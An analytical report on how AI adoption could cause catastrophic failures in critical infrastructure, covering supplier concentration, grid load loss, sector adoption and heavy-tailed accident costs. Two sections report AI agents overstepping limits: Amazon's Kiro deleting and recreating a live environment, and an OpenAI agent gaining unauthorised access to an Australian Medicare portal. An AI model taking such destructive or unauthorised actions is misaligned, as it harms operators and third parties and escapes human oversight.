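A component list could show that a controller contains a model, but not necessarily what the model can do to the equipment. Many operators also signed their contracts before anyone thought to ask for such a list. The operator's own firewall logs may therefore be more useful, since they can show when a device starts contacting an unfamiliar server after an update, which is worth investigating.

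OT suppliers are evidently building AI into their products increasingly often, but evidence that this has surprised an operator, let alone caused an accident, is at best anecdotal. In British finance, outside suppliers provide more than half of the most important AI systems, but the figures cover only systems that firms knew about and reported.

### Coding agents and Amazon's outages

A supplier could include AI-written code in a control system, and the operator would receive only the finished program. A fault in that code might stay hidden until rare conditions triggered it, as happened with the bug that disabled alarms in the 2003 blackout. Coding agents can also change live systems directly if engineers give them permission.

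In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage involving its own coding agent, Kiro. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder.

Amazon replied that user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, caused the outage, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. The newspaper had also reported a second incident, and Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false". But *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, a repost of the newspaper's story, quotes Amazon as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer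 facing AWS service". Amazon and the newspaper may partly disagree about what counts as an AWS outage.

An agent with broad permissions and no reviewer has a lot of authority, whatever its formal role. The agent therefore matters even though Amazon is probably right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer involved in December had broader permissions than expected. Employees told the newspaper that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers in these incidents had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which directly addresses this weakness.

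The outages of March 2026 are even more disputed. Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a *Financial Times* report that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, the one with the outdated wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

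These reports are evidence that AI tools can contribute to outages when checks are weak. They do not establish that AI-written code has brought down a cloud service, and none of the incidents involved industrial control software. An investigator tracing the cause of such an outage would need the history of code changes, with AI-assisted ones marked, and the logs of who approved them. The supplier usually holds both. If the account of the deleted reference is correct, even a company's internal review may not preserve a record of AI's part in an incident.

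### What CrowdStrike shows about shared suppliers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. The cause was an ordinary programming error, not AI. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, yet airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

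A hypothetical country shows how such a small share could do so much damage. It has 1,000 organisations, each with 100 computers, and ten of the organisations are hospitals. In both columns of the table, 1% of the country's computers fail.

| | Faults spread evenly | A faulty update from one supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that fail | 1,000 of 100,000 | 1,000 of 100,000 |
| Organisations that lose all their computers | 0 | 10 |
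| Hospitals that lose all their computers | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

When the faults are spread evenly, each organisation loses one computer and carries on. The supplier in the other column has only ten customers, but five of them are hospitals. Let $m$ be the supplier's share of all organisations and $c$ the number of times more common it is among critical operators. The share of critical operators that fail is

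$$m_c = c\,m$$

Here $m$ is 1% and $c$ is 50, so half the hospitals fail. Microsoft gave essentially this explanation for the real event, noting that many organisations that use CrowdStrike run critical services.

Services that depend on several organisations are even more exposed. Suppose a flight needs an airline, an airport and a baggage company, each with a 20% chance of using the faulty product. If they choose their suppliers independently, the chance that at least one fails is $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%.

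The same arithmetic applies to AI model suppliers. A model that 1% of organisations used could be in half of a country's hospitals, and nobody could tell this from the national adoption rate. An operator may also depend on the model through a contractor's software.

Outages at AI and cloud companies are common. On 20 August 2026 a failure at OpenAI stopped people from logging in to ChatGPT and reportedly affected the connections that other companies' software uses to reach its models, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI outage impacts logins, ChatGPT and APIs* (2026). In October 2025 a 15-hour AWS outage took many companies' sites and apps, including ChatGPT, offline. An operator who planned to fall back on ChatGPT if its AWS systems failed would have lost both that day.

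There seems to be no public case in which a model supplier's error disrupted several critical operators at once. Such an error could be harder to notice than the CrowdStrike failure, because a crashed computer is obvious within seconds but an updated model could give plausible wrong answers for days. An operator can find its exposure by listing its suppliers' suppliers and then running a drill with the AI service switched off.

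### An uninvited agent in Australia

*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public medical spending, and OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model at the time. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and the Australian government has seen no sign of a wider breach of its network. The portal provided statistics, so nobody's medical care depended on it.

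The delay in discovering the breach is more worrying than the damage. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events from emails and messages tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government address for security tip-offs | 83 |
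| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |

The breach went unnoticed at the agency for 84 days, and the agency took about four days to act after its staff saw the email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The agency's access logs could in principle have revealed the agent, but a foreign company's record revealed it instead. The agent would not have appeared in an Australian survey of AI adoption, because the agency was not using it.

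OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents took unintended actions. This makes unauthorised entry by AI agents better documented than shadow AI, though the count is OpenAI's own and depends on how thoroughly it has searched its records. Anthropic, whose agents have also hacked other organisations' websites, told the inquiry that it had found no cases in Australia like OpenAI's. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The known Australian cases involved websites and data, so they are weak evidence about how easily an agent could reach a pump or a power line.

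### Data centres that leave the grid together

AI can also affect a critical system through its demand for electricity. At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds, according to NERC's *Incident Review*. The grid's protection cleared each one within 66 milliseconds, as it should have, but the voltage nearby dipped every time.

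Many data centres have a control that counts such dips and switches to backup power after a set number, typically three in a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at once. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand. Most of that demand stayed off the grid for hours because operators have to manually reconnect a data centre that has switched over this way.

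Grid planners prepare for the loss of a large power station, but they had not planned for losing this much demand. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) counts about 60 separate connections that lost between 2 and 85 MW each. None of these losses would have mattered much alone, but they happened together because the data centres responded to the same dips in similar ways. This makes the event a common-mode failure, even though no equipment in the data centres broke.

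When demand disappears, frequency and voltage rise. In 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, which was not a concern, but operators had to switch off some equipment to bring the voltage back to normal. Another large loss of demand followed in February 2025. PJM puts it at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer gave 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

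The loss on 22 July 2026 was much larger. After a line failed in Northern Virginia, 2,970 MW of data-centre demand switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to switch over. The small cascade cut total demand on PJM's grid by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and the grid suffered no significant harm. Rising voltage also spread the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, by disconnecting power stations.

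NERC attributes the 2024 loss to data centres in general, so its account doesn't show how much was due to AI, and no AI system made a mistake. A blackout that started this way would therefore not strictly be an AI accident as defined at the start, although an assessor could reasonably count it as a risk of AI's growth. The breadth of adoption that matters here is across the whole market the data centres serve, since a state with few AI users could still have a large concentration of data centres.

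Regulators have begun to respond. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for data centres and other computing loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The first set is due by the end of the year and will not require data centres to stay connected through brief voltage dips. PJM does not expect the standards to cover that until 2027.

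The proposed standards would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). The connections in the 2024 event lost about 25 MW each on average, so the standards could fail to cover part of a similar loss unless regulators count neighbouring connections as one load. In November, PJM asked FERC to approve PJM's own rules for staying connected (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*). Texas is already introducing mandatory rules for this (Bell, 2026, *Unpacking Texas' New Grid Reliability Rules For Data Centers*).

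### What separated networks and change control can block

Many operators keep their operational technology (OT) on a separate network from their office computers and the internet. CISA recommends sending data out of the OT network to AI systems without giving those systems lasting access to the network. An AI tool in the office can then analyse readings from a turbine but has no path back to the turbine's controller. According to CISA, companies typically use predictive models close to the equipment and language models on their business networks. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT.

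Under change control, someone other than the person proposing a change reviews it, tests it where possible and records the old setting. This could have stopped the wrong limit on the gas compressor, but the supervisor signed the change without comparing the limit with the manual.

| Route | Record that would reveal it | Separated network | Change control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use of public AI | Change forms that ask for the source of each value | Does not block it, because people carry the advice across | Blocks it if the reviewer checks the source |
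| AI in a supplier's update | Component lists, release notes and new outgoing connections | Blocks features that need the internet | Blocks it if the operator examines updates before installing them |
| AI-written code | The supplier's code history and approval logs | Does not block it | Catches faults that appear in tests |
| Shared suppliers | A list of suppliers' suppliers, and drills without the service | Protects equipment that can run without the service | Cannot stop a supplier from changing a model on its own servers |
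| Uninvited agents | Access logs of the operator and the AI developer | Blocks most ways in | Does not block entry |
| Data-centre demand | Grid measurements during voltage dips | Does not block it | Does not block it; the grid needs rules for connected loads |

Both protections have gaps. Engineers may open a temporary connection for a supplier's remote maintenance and forget to close it. Change control delays updates while they are tested, so known security faults stay open for longer. A sensible compromise is to install an update on a few machines first and wait before installing it on the rest. Some CrowdStrike customers thought they had this protection because they had chosen to run an older version of the program, but the faulty file belonged to a type of update that CrowdStrike sent to every version at once.

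## Whether high-consequence sectors adopt AI late or early

The argument for worrying less assumes that operators of critical systems adopt AI late. A sector can be late in one respect and early in another, so an assessor should separate three dates: when the sector first let any machine act by itself, when it began using new AI methods, and when it gave those methods authority.

Nuclear power adopted automatic safety controls decades before fully digital ones. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had a safety rod that dropped automatically when the neutron count passed a set level. Oconee in South Carolina became the first American plant with a fully digital reactor protection system in 2011. There seems to be no public case of a plant giving a learned model control of its safety systems.

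### Old methods in decisions about people

The main evidence that high-consequence sectors adopt AI late is a set of 47 applications that Wang, Kapoor and colleagues compiled for *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) from 387 reports, articles and web pages. Each seemed to use machine learning to predict something about individuals and then make decisions about them, such as whether to release a defendant or approve a loan. Two of the group, Narayanan and Kapoor, later wrote in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that most of the applications used decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression on a few hand-picked variables. They found few random forests, which combine many decision trees, and no transformers, the technology behind language models.

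Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this lag to safety, but Wang and colleagues also give evidence for a different explanation, that new methods may barely improve predictions about people, which gives institutions little reason to adopt them whether or not they are safe. The credit-scoring company FICO kept regression after finding that complex models predicted only slightly better and were harder to interpret. A simple formula with two inputs predicted rearrest nearly as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with access to 137. This reason for delay doesn't apply to recognising objects in satellite images, where learned models are far better than the software they replaced.

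We can also learn little about infrastructure from these applications, because the definition excludes systems that do not make decisions about individuals, such as power-grid demand forecasts and missile-warning filters. The search covered newspaper articles, papers from a 2021 machine-learning conference, data-science competitions and a few reports, so most of the material predates ChatGPT. This material is decent evidence that institutions that judge people tend to keep simple models, but it barely helps predict when a grid operator would adopt a neural network.

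Some of these old methods had a lot of authority, so a method's age is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. The lender Upstart claimed that more than 75% of its loan decisions were fully automated, and the makers of Velogica, a life insurance tool, claimed that people underwrote less than 5% of applications. In the Netherlands, an algorithm deployed in 2013 led to 30,000 parents being wrongly accused of welfare fraud, and the cabinet resigned over it.

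### Epic's sepsis tool

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of why complex models spread slowly is a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which supplies record systems to American hospitals, built the tool, and it did well in the company's own tests but much worse in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

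The table compares the two versions. AUC is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 2018 | 2022 |
| Method | Regression | Boosted decision trees |
| AUC in Epic's tests | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| AUC in an outside study | 0.63 | 0.82–0.92 |
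| Use in August 2025 | More than 100 organisations | 95 organisations with 731 hospitals |

The 0.63 comes from *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), which examined 38,455 hospital stays. The tool missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays, so out of 1,000 patients, about 180 would set off an alert. Only about 23 of them would have sepsis, and the tool would miss another 47 who had it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found 0.65, so the result was not peculiar to one hospital.

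The second version is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had first tuned it to local data (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

This history fits poorly with the claim that adoption is slow. The first version used a form of regression, an old and fairly simple method, but failed in the way that Narayanan and Kapoor expect complex methods to fail. Hundreds of hospitals already had it by the time the 2021 study appeared. The second version uses a method closely related to the random forests they rarely found, and it reached 731 hospitals before anyone had published an outside test across several health systems. The FDA first authorised an AI diagnostic tool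 for sepsis only in April 2024, and another company made that tool.

Hospitals adopted the tool early for a task where a missed case can kill, but they gave it little formal authority. It alerts staff, who decide on treatment. Hospitals have also been slow to drop the first version, which more than 100 organisations were still using four years after the 2021 study.

### Approval in aviation and nuclear plants

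Civil aviation is much better evidence that high-consequence sectors adopt AI late, although it has trusted automation for decades. A British Trident airliner made an automatic touchdown with passengers aboard in 1965. Aviation regulators require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which by convention means about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers support the claim that critical software meets this standard partly by tracing its code back to written requirements. They can't do this in the same way for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training data.

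Testing alone can't fill the gap. To show at 95% confidence that failures happen less often than a rate $\lambda$, a manufacturer needs about

$$T = \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

hours of operation without one. For one failure in a billion hours, that is 3 billion hours, or 100 aircraft flying without a break for about 3,400 years. The manufacturer must therefore limit what the learned part can do, or surround it with conventional software that can overrule it.

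Regulators are still writing the rules for approving such systems. The EU's aviation safety agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. In July 2026 the EU amended its aviation law so that more of the rules written under it must take account of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment leaves aviation's own approval bodies and procedures in place. Meanwhile, an airline can use AI to plan maintenance or crew schedules without proving that it fails anywhere near as rarely as once in a billion hours.

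Nuclear plants are in a similar position. In 2024 the Diablo Canyon plant in California announced a generative AI tool for searching its documents, which would be at level 1 on the NRC's scale, where AI does not affect safety or control. The NRC would have to review an AI system that could trigger or prevent a rapid reactor shutdown before a plant could use it. A presidential order of May 2025 told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The order is not about AI, but with less time the NRC may examine novel software less thoroughly.

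### Sectors that automated first

Air defence was among the first fields to use computers, and computers soon controlled part of the response. In 1958, when few companies owned a computer, the US Air Force began operating SAGE, a network built to stop Soviet bombers. Its computers combined data from many radars, calculated where fighters should fly to meet an intruder, and could send steering commands directly to an aircraft's autopilot, though people still decided which aircraft to attack.

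Electricity companies also adopted automation early. By the 1950s many used automatic generation control, which adjusts power stations every few seconds to match demand. The Toronto Stock Exchange introduced computerised trading in 1977, and by 2010 trading programs were fast enough to help drive buyers out of a market within minutes.

None of these systems used modern machine learning, so they are evidence that these sectors automated early and gave automated systems authority early, but not that the sectors are eager to adopt new AI methods. In each case, people were too slow for the work. A person can't adjust dozens of generators every four seconds, for example. Where AI offers a similar speed advantage, this record is a reason to expect operators to hand over authority sooner than the average firm would.

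The armed forces appear to be early users of new AI methods. The Pentagon signed contracts with four developers of frontier models in 2025, and a language model was reportedly ranking targets within Maven by early 2026, a little over three years after the release of ChatGPT. Boosted decision trees, by comparison, took about 20 years to get from statistics journals to Epic's sepsis tool. The language model's reported role is advisory, and it is harder to judge from outside whether the armed forces are early or late in giving AI authority over decisions.

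### Six sectors compared

The table describes typical practice in 2026. Individual operators may differ a great deal, and for defence the public evidence is thin.

| Sector | Use of newer AI | Authority | Who approves it | Urgency of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Intelligence analysis and targeting | Learned tools advise; some older air-defence systems can fire automatically | The armed forces themselves | Extreme in war |
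| Finance | Fraud detection, research, customer service | Conventional programs trade within limits; few agents have broad autonomy | Firms, under supervisors who seldom approve each system in advance | High in trading, lower in payments |
| Power grids | Live forecasts; pilots in control rooms | Relays and generator controls act automatically; learned tools advise | Mostly the operators, under reliability standards | Low for grid operators |
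| Aviation | Mostly planning and maintenance | Autopilots follow fixed rules | Regulators, before flight | Moderate between manufacturers |
| Nuclear plants | Document search and paperwork | Shutdown systems follow fixed limits | Regulators, for anything that affects safety | Low |
| Medicine | Image analysis and alerts | Mostly advisory; a few devices give a result without a specialist | Regulators for many devices, hospitals for much other software | Moderate |

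Every sector in the table, except perhaps medicine, gave conventional automation some authority long ago. No sector is known to give newer AI broad authority over its most dangerous functions. The sectors differ most in how widely they use newer AI for advice.

### Why some sectors move first

An operator compares what it gains from a system with what it would lose in an accident, which may be much less than society would lose. Let $G$ be the yearly gain, $p$ the yearly chance of an accident, $H$ the total harm, and $s$ the share of the harm that the operator would pay for. Deployment is profitable when

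$$G > p\,s\,H$$

Suppose an AI controller saves a company $10 million a year and has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million a year, so a company that had to pay for all of it would refuse to deploy the controller. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion, its own expected loss is only $2 million a year, and it would expect to profit from deployment. A civilian accident may mainly hurt the country that allowed it, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but the company that deployed the AI may bear only a small part of the harm.

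Liability cannot fully explain why some sectors adopt AI late. US law has capped the liability of nuclear operators since 1957, yet nuclear plants are still among the slowest adopters. The more likely reason is that they need regulatory approval. But other things can hold a sector back too, since grid operators have also been slow to use machine-learning tools in control rooms, where most software does not need a regulator's approval.

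People correct errors faster when they can see them. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where accidents are fairly easy to trace to a product, with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the products do. A plane crash brings a public investigation. When a sepsis tool misses a patient who then dies, the death looks like an ordinary result of the disease, and researchers found the pattern of misses only by studying thousands of hospital stays. Military errors are often visible to the victims but classified at home, so outsiders have little power to force a correction.

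Competition makes waiting more harmful to an organization. A grid operator usually has no rival in its territory and loses little by running a pilot for another year. But a trading firm that reacts a millisecond late may lose most of its business, and an air force that expects its enemy to decide faster may fear losing a war. In such cases the gain $G$ becomes so large that even a careful commander who expected to bear all the blame might deploy AI.

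Six sectors are too few to measure how much each of at least four causes contributes. Defence has most of the conditions for early adoption and nuclear power has most of those for late adoption, so these two cases would fit several theories. Medicine is more informative because the same hospitals use both devices that need approval and software that doesn't.

### Testing the role of regulation on the EU's delay

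Narayanan and Kapoor list the EU's AI Act among the limits on high-consequence uses. Its duties for high-risk systems, which include risk management and human oversight, were due to start on 2 August 2026 for many uses, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

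The delays are 16 and 12 months. *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force and added two prohibited practices, so it was not a general retreat. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delays to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. That explanation is about regulators not being ready, rather than operators being cautious.

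The duties had not yet applied to anyone, so they can't have slowed European operators before 2026 unless operators were holding back in anticipation. Sector rules, technical limits and ordinary caution must have been the main causes, and the postponement leaves those in place. But it weakens the forecast that regulation will keep adoption slow in high-risk uses, because one of the laws behind that forecast will not apply to infrastructure operators until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

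Even then, two details could reduce the Act's effect. Under the amendment, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation are excluded. A program sold to save fuel at a power station might therefore not count, even if its errors could overload a line, although other parts of the law may still cover it. The Act also has a grace period for systems already on the market, which gives suppliers a reason to sell early. It has never covered purely military systems.

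The delay will allow a rough test of whether the prospect of regulation slows adoption. European aviation still requires prior approval, while infrastructure operators have 16 extra months without the new duties. If infrastructure operators give AI much more authority before December 2027 and aviation does not, the prospect of regulation was probably holding the operators back. If neither changes, other causes matter more. A rush just before the deadline would be ambiguous, because suppliers could be trying to qualify for the grace period.

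### What would show that the lag is shrinking

An assessor can measure the lag as the time from a method's public release to its use in a particular critical function, recording separately when it only advises and when it can act. Epic's products show why the distinction matters. In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Epic and Microsoft announced that hospitals were starting to use it to draft replies to patients. The lag had fallen from about 20 years to weeks, but drafting replies is much less dangerous than detecting sepsis, and staff reviewed the drafts.

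Coding is another field where the lag has nearly disappeared. *AI is Not Normal Technology* claims that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had written about 90% of its own code. Programmers can test most code before release and undo a bad change, which a control room often can't do, so fast adoption there doesn't show that grid operators will follow. Better signs would be these:

- An aviation or nuclear regulator approves a learned model for a function whose failure could destroy an aircraft or damage a reactor core.
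- Grid operators turn control-room pilots into permanent tools within a year or two, then remove the step where a person approves each action.
- An armed force lets a language model assign units to targets, with people able only to veto.
- Operators accept new versions of a model without repeating the tests that they required for the first one.

A sector can adopt AI late on average and still contain an early adopter, whose deployment can matter most. Suppose a country has 50 critical operators, and each has only a 5% chance of giving a new kind of AI real authority within three years of its release. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. The sector would still look late in any survey, because typically 47 or 48 of the 50 would not yet have given the AI that authority.

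## How to estimate exposure weighted by consequence

If two or three of a country's 50 critical operators have given a new kind of AI real authority, an assessor needs a way to compare the risk they create with the risk from everybody else's AI. The simplest way is to estimate the expected loss from each deployment and add the results. Let $p_i$ be the chance that deployment $i$ fails in a given year, and $H_i$ the loss if it does. The country's expected yearly loss is

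$$L = \sum_i p_i H_i$$

The following example uses invented numbers.

| | Ordinary deployments | Critical deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Chance that each fails in a year | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Loss from each failure | $100,000 | $100 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $1 billion |

The critical deployments are 0.001% of the total but account for 91% of the expected loss. This result assumes that both groups fail equally often, but operators of critical systems usually test more and take fewer risks.

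| Failure rate of critical deployments | Their expected loss per year | Their share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Same as ordinary ones | $1 billion | 91% |
| 10 times lower | $100 million | 50% |
| 100 times lower | $10 million | 9% |

In this example, the few critical deployments account for most of the expected loss only if they are less than ten times as safe as ordinary ones.

*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) estimates that the yearly chance of core damage at an American reactor fell about a hundredfold after the Three Mile Island accident, so an improvement of that size is possible. However, the industry made it only after a partial meltdown, and the safety retrofits that followed worldwide cost $100–200 billion, according to *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (2018), from the same group. Thapa and colleagues write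 that infrastructure operators are adopting generative and agentic AI faster than methods for assuring its safety are maturing. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence before assuming that a new AI system in a control room is even ten times safer than one in an office.

The share of expected loss also differs from the share of catastrophes. Suppose the assessor counts any single event that costs more than $10 billion as a catastrophe. If the ordinary deployments fail independently, about 1,000 of them fail each year, and the yearly total stays close to $100 million. None of those failures is a catastrophe. The ten critical deployments have about a 1% chance per year of causing one, or 0.01% if they are a hundred times safer. Even at 0.01%, they would cause all the catastrophes but only 9% of the expected loss.

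### When ordinary deployments fail together

That conclusion depends on the ordinary deployments failing independently. A shared fault that hit all one million of them would cost $100 billion, as much as the failure of a critical system. Expected loss does not capture this danger. In both columns of the next table, each ordinary deployment has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, but in the right-hand column every failure comes from the same fault, such as a bad model update.

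| | Separate causes | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| A typical year | About 1,000 failures, costing $100 million | No failures |
| The worst year in 1,000 | About 1,100 failures, costing $110 million | 1,000,000 failures, costing $100 billion |

An assessor should therefore report two numbers, the expected loss and the chance of a single event above the catastrophe threshold.

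A real fault would seldom reach every user. If the supplier served 30% of the deployments, the loss would be $30 billion. A supplier could keep the loss far lower by sending each update to a few customers first, which CrowdStrike did not do with its faulty file in 2024. But the loss per deployment could also be higher than usual when many deployments fail at once. A firm whose invoicing fails can normally hire an outside accountant, but that won't help if the accountant's software has failed too.

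A loss of $100 billion spread over a million offices may not be a catastrophic accident in the sense used here, because if every firm loses a week of paperwork, the economy suffers but perhaps nobody dies. The fault becomes catastrophic if it also stops pharmacies from filling prescriptions or shops from getting food. The assessor therefore needs to know which services would be affected, as well as how many deployments share a supplier. Maps of pipes and power lines don't show shared suppliers.

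### Other ways breadth changes the risk

Wide use of AI can make a critical failure more expensive. Suppose a failure of the payment system costs $100 billion in a country where shops and banks can still process transactions by hand. If AI has taken over that work and few people remember how to do it, the same failure might cost $200 billion. The expected loss doubles even though the payment system is as reliable as before. The Polish study of colonoscopies suggests that skills can fade within months, but nobody has measured this loss of skill across an economy.

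Dependence can also keep a faulty system running longer, which gives the fault time to do more harm. A water company may suspect that its model is giving bad advice but hesitate to switch it off if its maintenance contractor, laboratory and emergency planners all rely on the model's output.

However, ordinary use can reveal faults before they reach critical systems. Suppose each deployment of a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of triggering a particular fault. Ten critical systems would trigger it about once in 1,000 years, so their operators would probably get no warning of it. A million offices would trigger it about 100 times a year, and somebody would probably notice within about a week. Operators of critical systems who waited three months before installing the same version would avoid the fault.

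This is a benefit of breadth, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that organisations learn from less critical uses first. But it only works if users report the fault, the developer recognises it, and the critical operator runs the same version as the offices. Office use also can't trigger a fault that appears only when a satellite detects an unfamiliar rocket or a grid loses three lines in an hour.

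### Why averages mislead

So far each failure has had a fixed cost, but real losses vary enormously, and in some fields a few accidents make up most of the total. Nuclear power is a well-studied example. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimated the costs of 174 nuclear accidents since 1946, counting each death as $6 million, and found that the 2011 Fukushima disaster accounted for nearly 60% of the total. The journal version (2017) put the combined cost of Chernobyl and Fukushima at nearly five times that of the other 173 events.

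For accidents after 1980 that cost more than $u$, or $20 million, the 2015 version found that the share costing more than $x$ was roughly

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{u}\right)^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.55$$

With this value, accidents ten times as costly are only about 3.5 times as rare. (Blackouts ten times as large, by comparison, are about 20 times as rare.)

| Cost of the accident | Number out of 1,000 |
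|---|---|
| More than $20 million | 1,000 |
| More than $200 million | 282 |
| More than $2 billion | 79 |
| More than $20 billion | 22 |
| More than $200 billion | 6 |

Each row has fewer accidents, but their cost rises faster than their number falls. The average loss is therefore infinite unless losses have a maximum, and nobody has data on what that maximum is. The study's estimate of the expected loss for all the world's reactors is about $1.5 billion a year if Fukushima was about as bad as an accident can get, and about $5.5 billion a year if an accident could be ten times worse.

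An average from a short record will usually be too low. With the distribution in the table, an industry that has had 20 accidents has a 64% chance of having had none above $20 billion. Its average would then look modest until the first very large accident, which could make it several times higher. Most uses of AI in critical systems have a record much shorter than 20 accidents.

A fall in minor accidents may also make a system seem safer than it is. After Three Mile Island, the median cost of a nuclear accident fell from $283 million to $77 million, but extreme accidents made up a larger share. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better safety measures suppressed moderate accidents without removing the extreme ones. They acknowledge that the industry may also have begun to report more small events, which would lower the median without making any plant safer.

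"Dragon kings" are accidents so large that they do not fit the pattern of smaller ones, perhaps because a cascade begins once an accident passes a certain point. If they exist, nobody can estimate the worst accidents by extrapolating from minor ones. The evidence for them is moderately good for radiation releases, where the four largest form a separate cluster, but it rests on only 15 releases. The evidence is weaker for costs.

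### How far to trust the nuclear figures

Some nuclear experts object that past accidents reveal little about future ones because every reactor is different and the industry fixes its weaknesses after each accident. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers have the same problem with every kind of customer and still find stable patterns. This reply supports estimates of the general distribution of losses better than estimates of the chance of another Fukushima. In 2015 the team estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. By 2017 it had changed the period for that 50% chance to between 60 and 150 years, depending on the model.

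Independent work leaves the rate equally uncertain. Rose and Sweeting estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign of learning, depending on which list of accidents they used. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, they also discuss whether accidents at one site are independent, which affects the rate because three reactors melted at Fukushima. The world's reactors had run for about 15,000 years in total by 2018. If the three Fukushima meltdowns count separately, there were five damaged cores, or one per 3,000 reactor-years. If they count as one accident, there were three accidents, or one per 5,000.

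The most useful criticism comes from Wheatley and Sornette, who co-wrote the study and helped build the 2018 database. They and their colleagues describe this database as much better than the earlier one. It confirms that a few accidents account for most of the cost, with Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima making up about 80% of the total for 870 civilian events. But it also shows that even a famous accident's cost is uncertain. It puts Chernobyl at $213–356 billion, while the 2015 paper implied roughly $30 billion.

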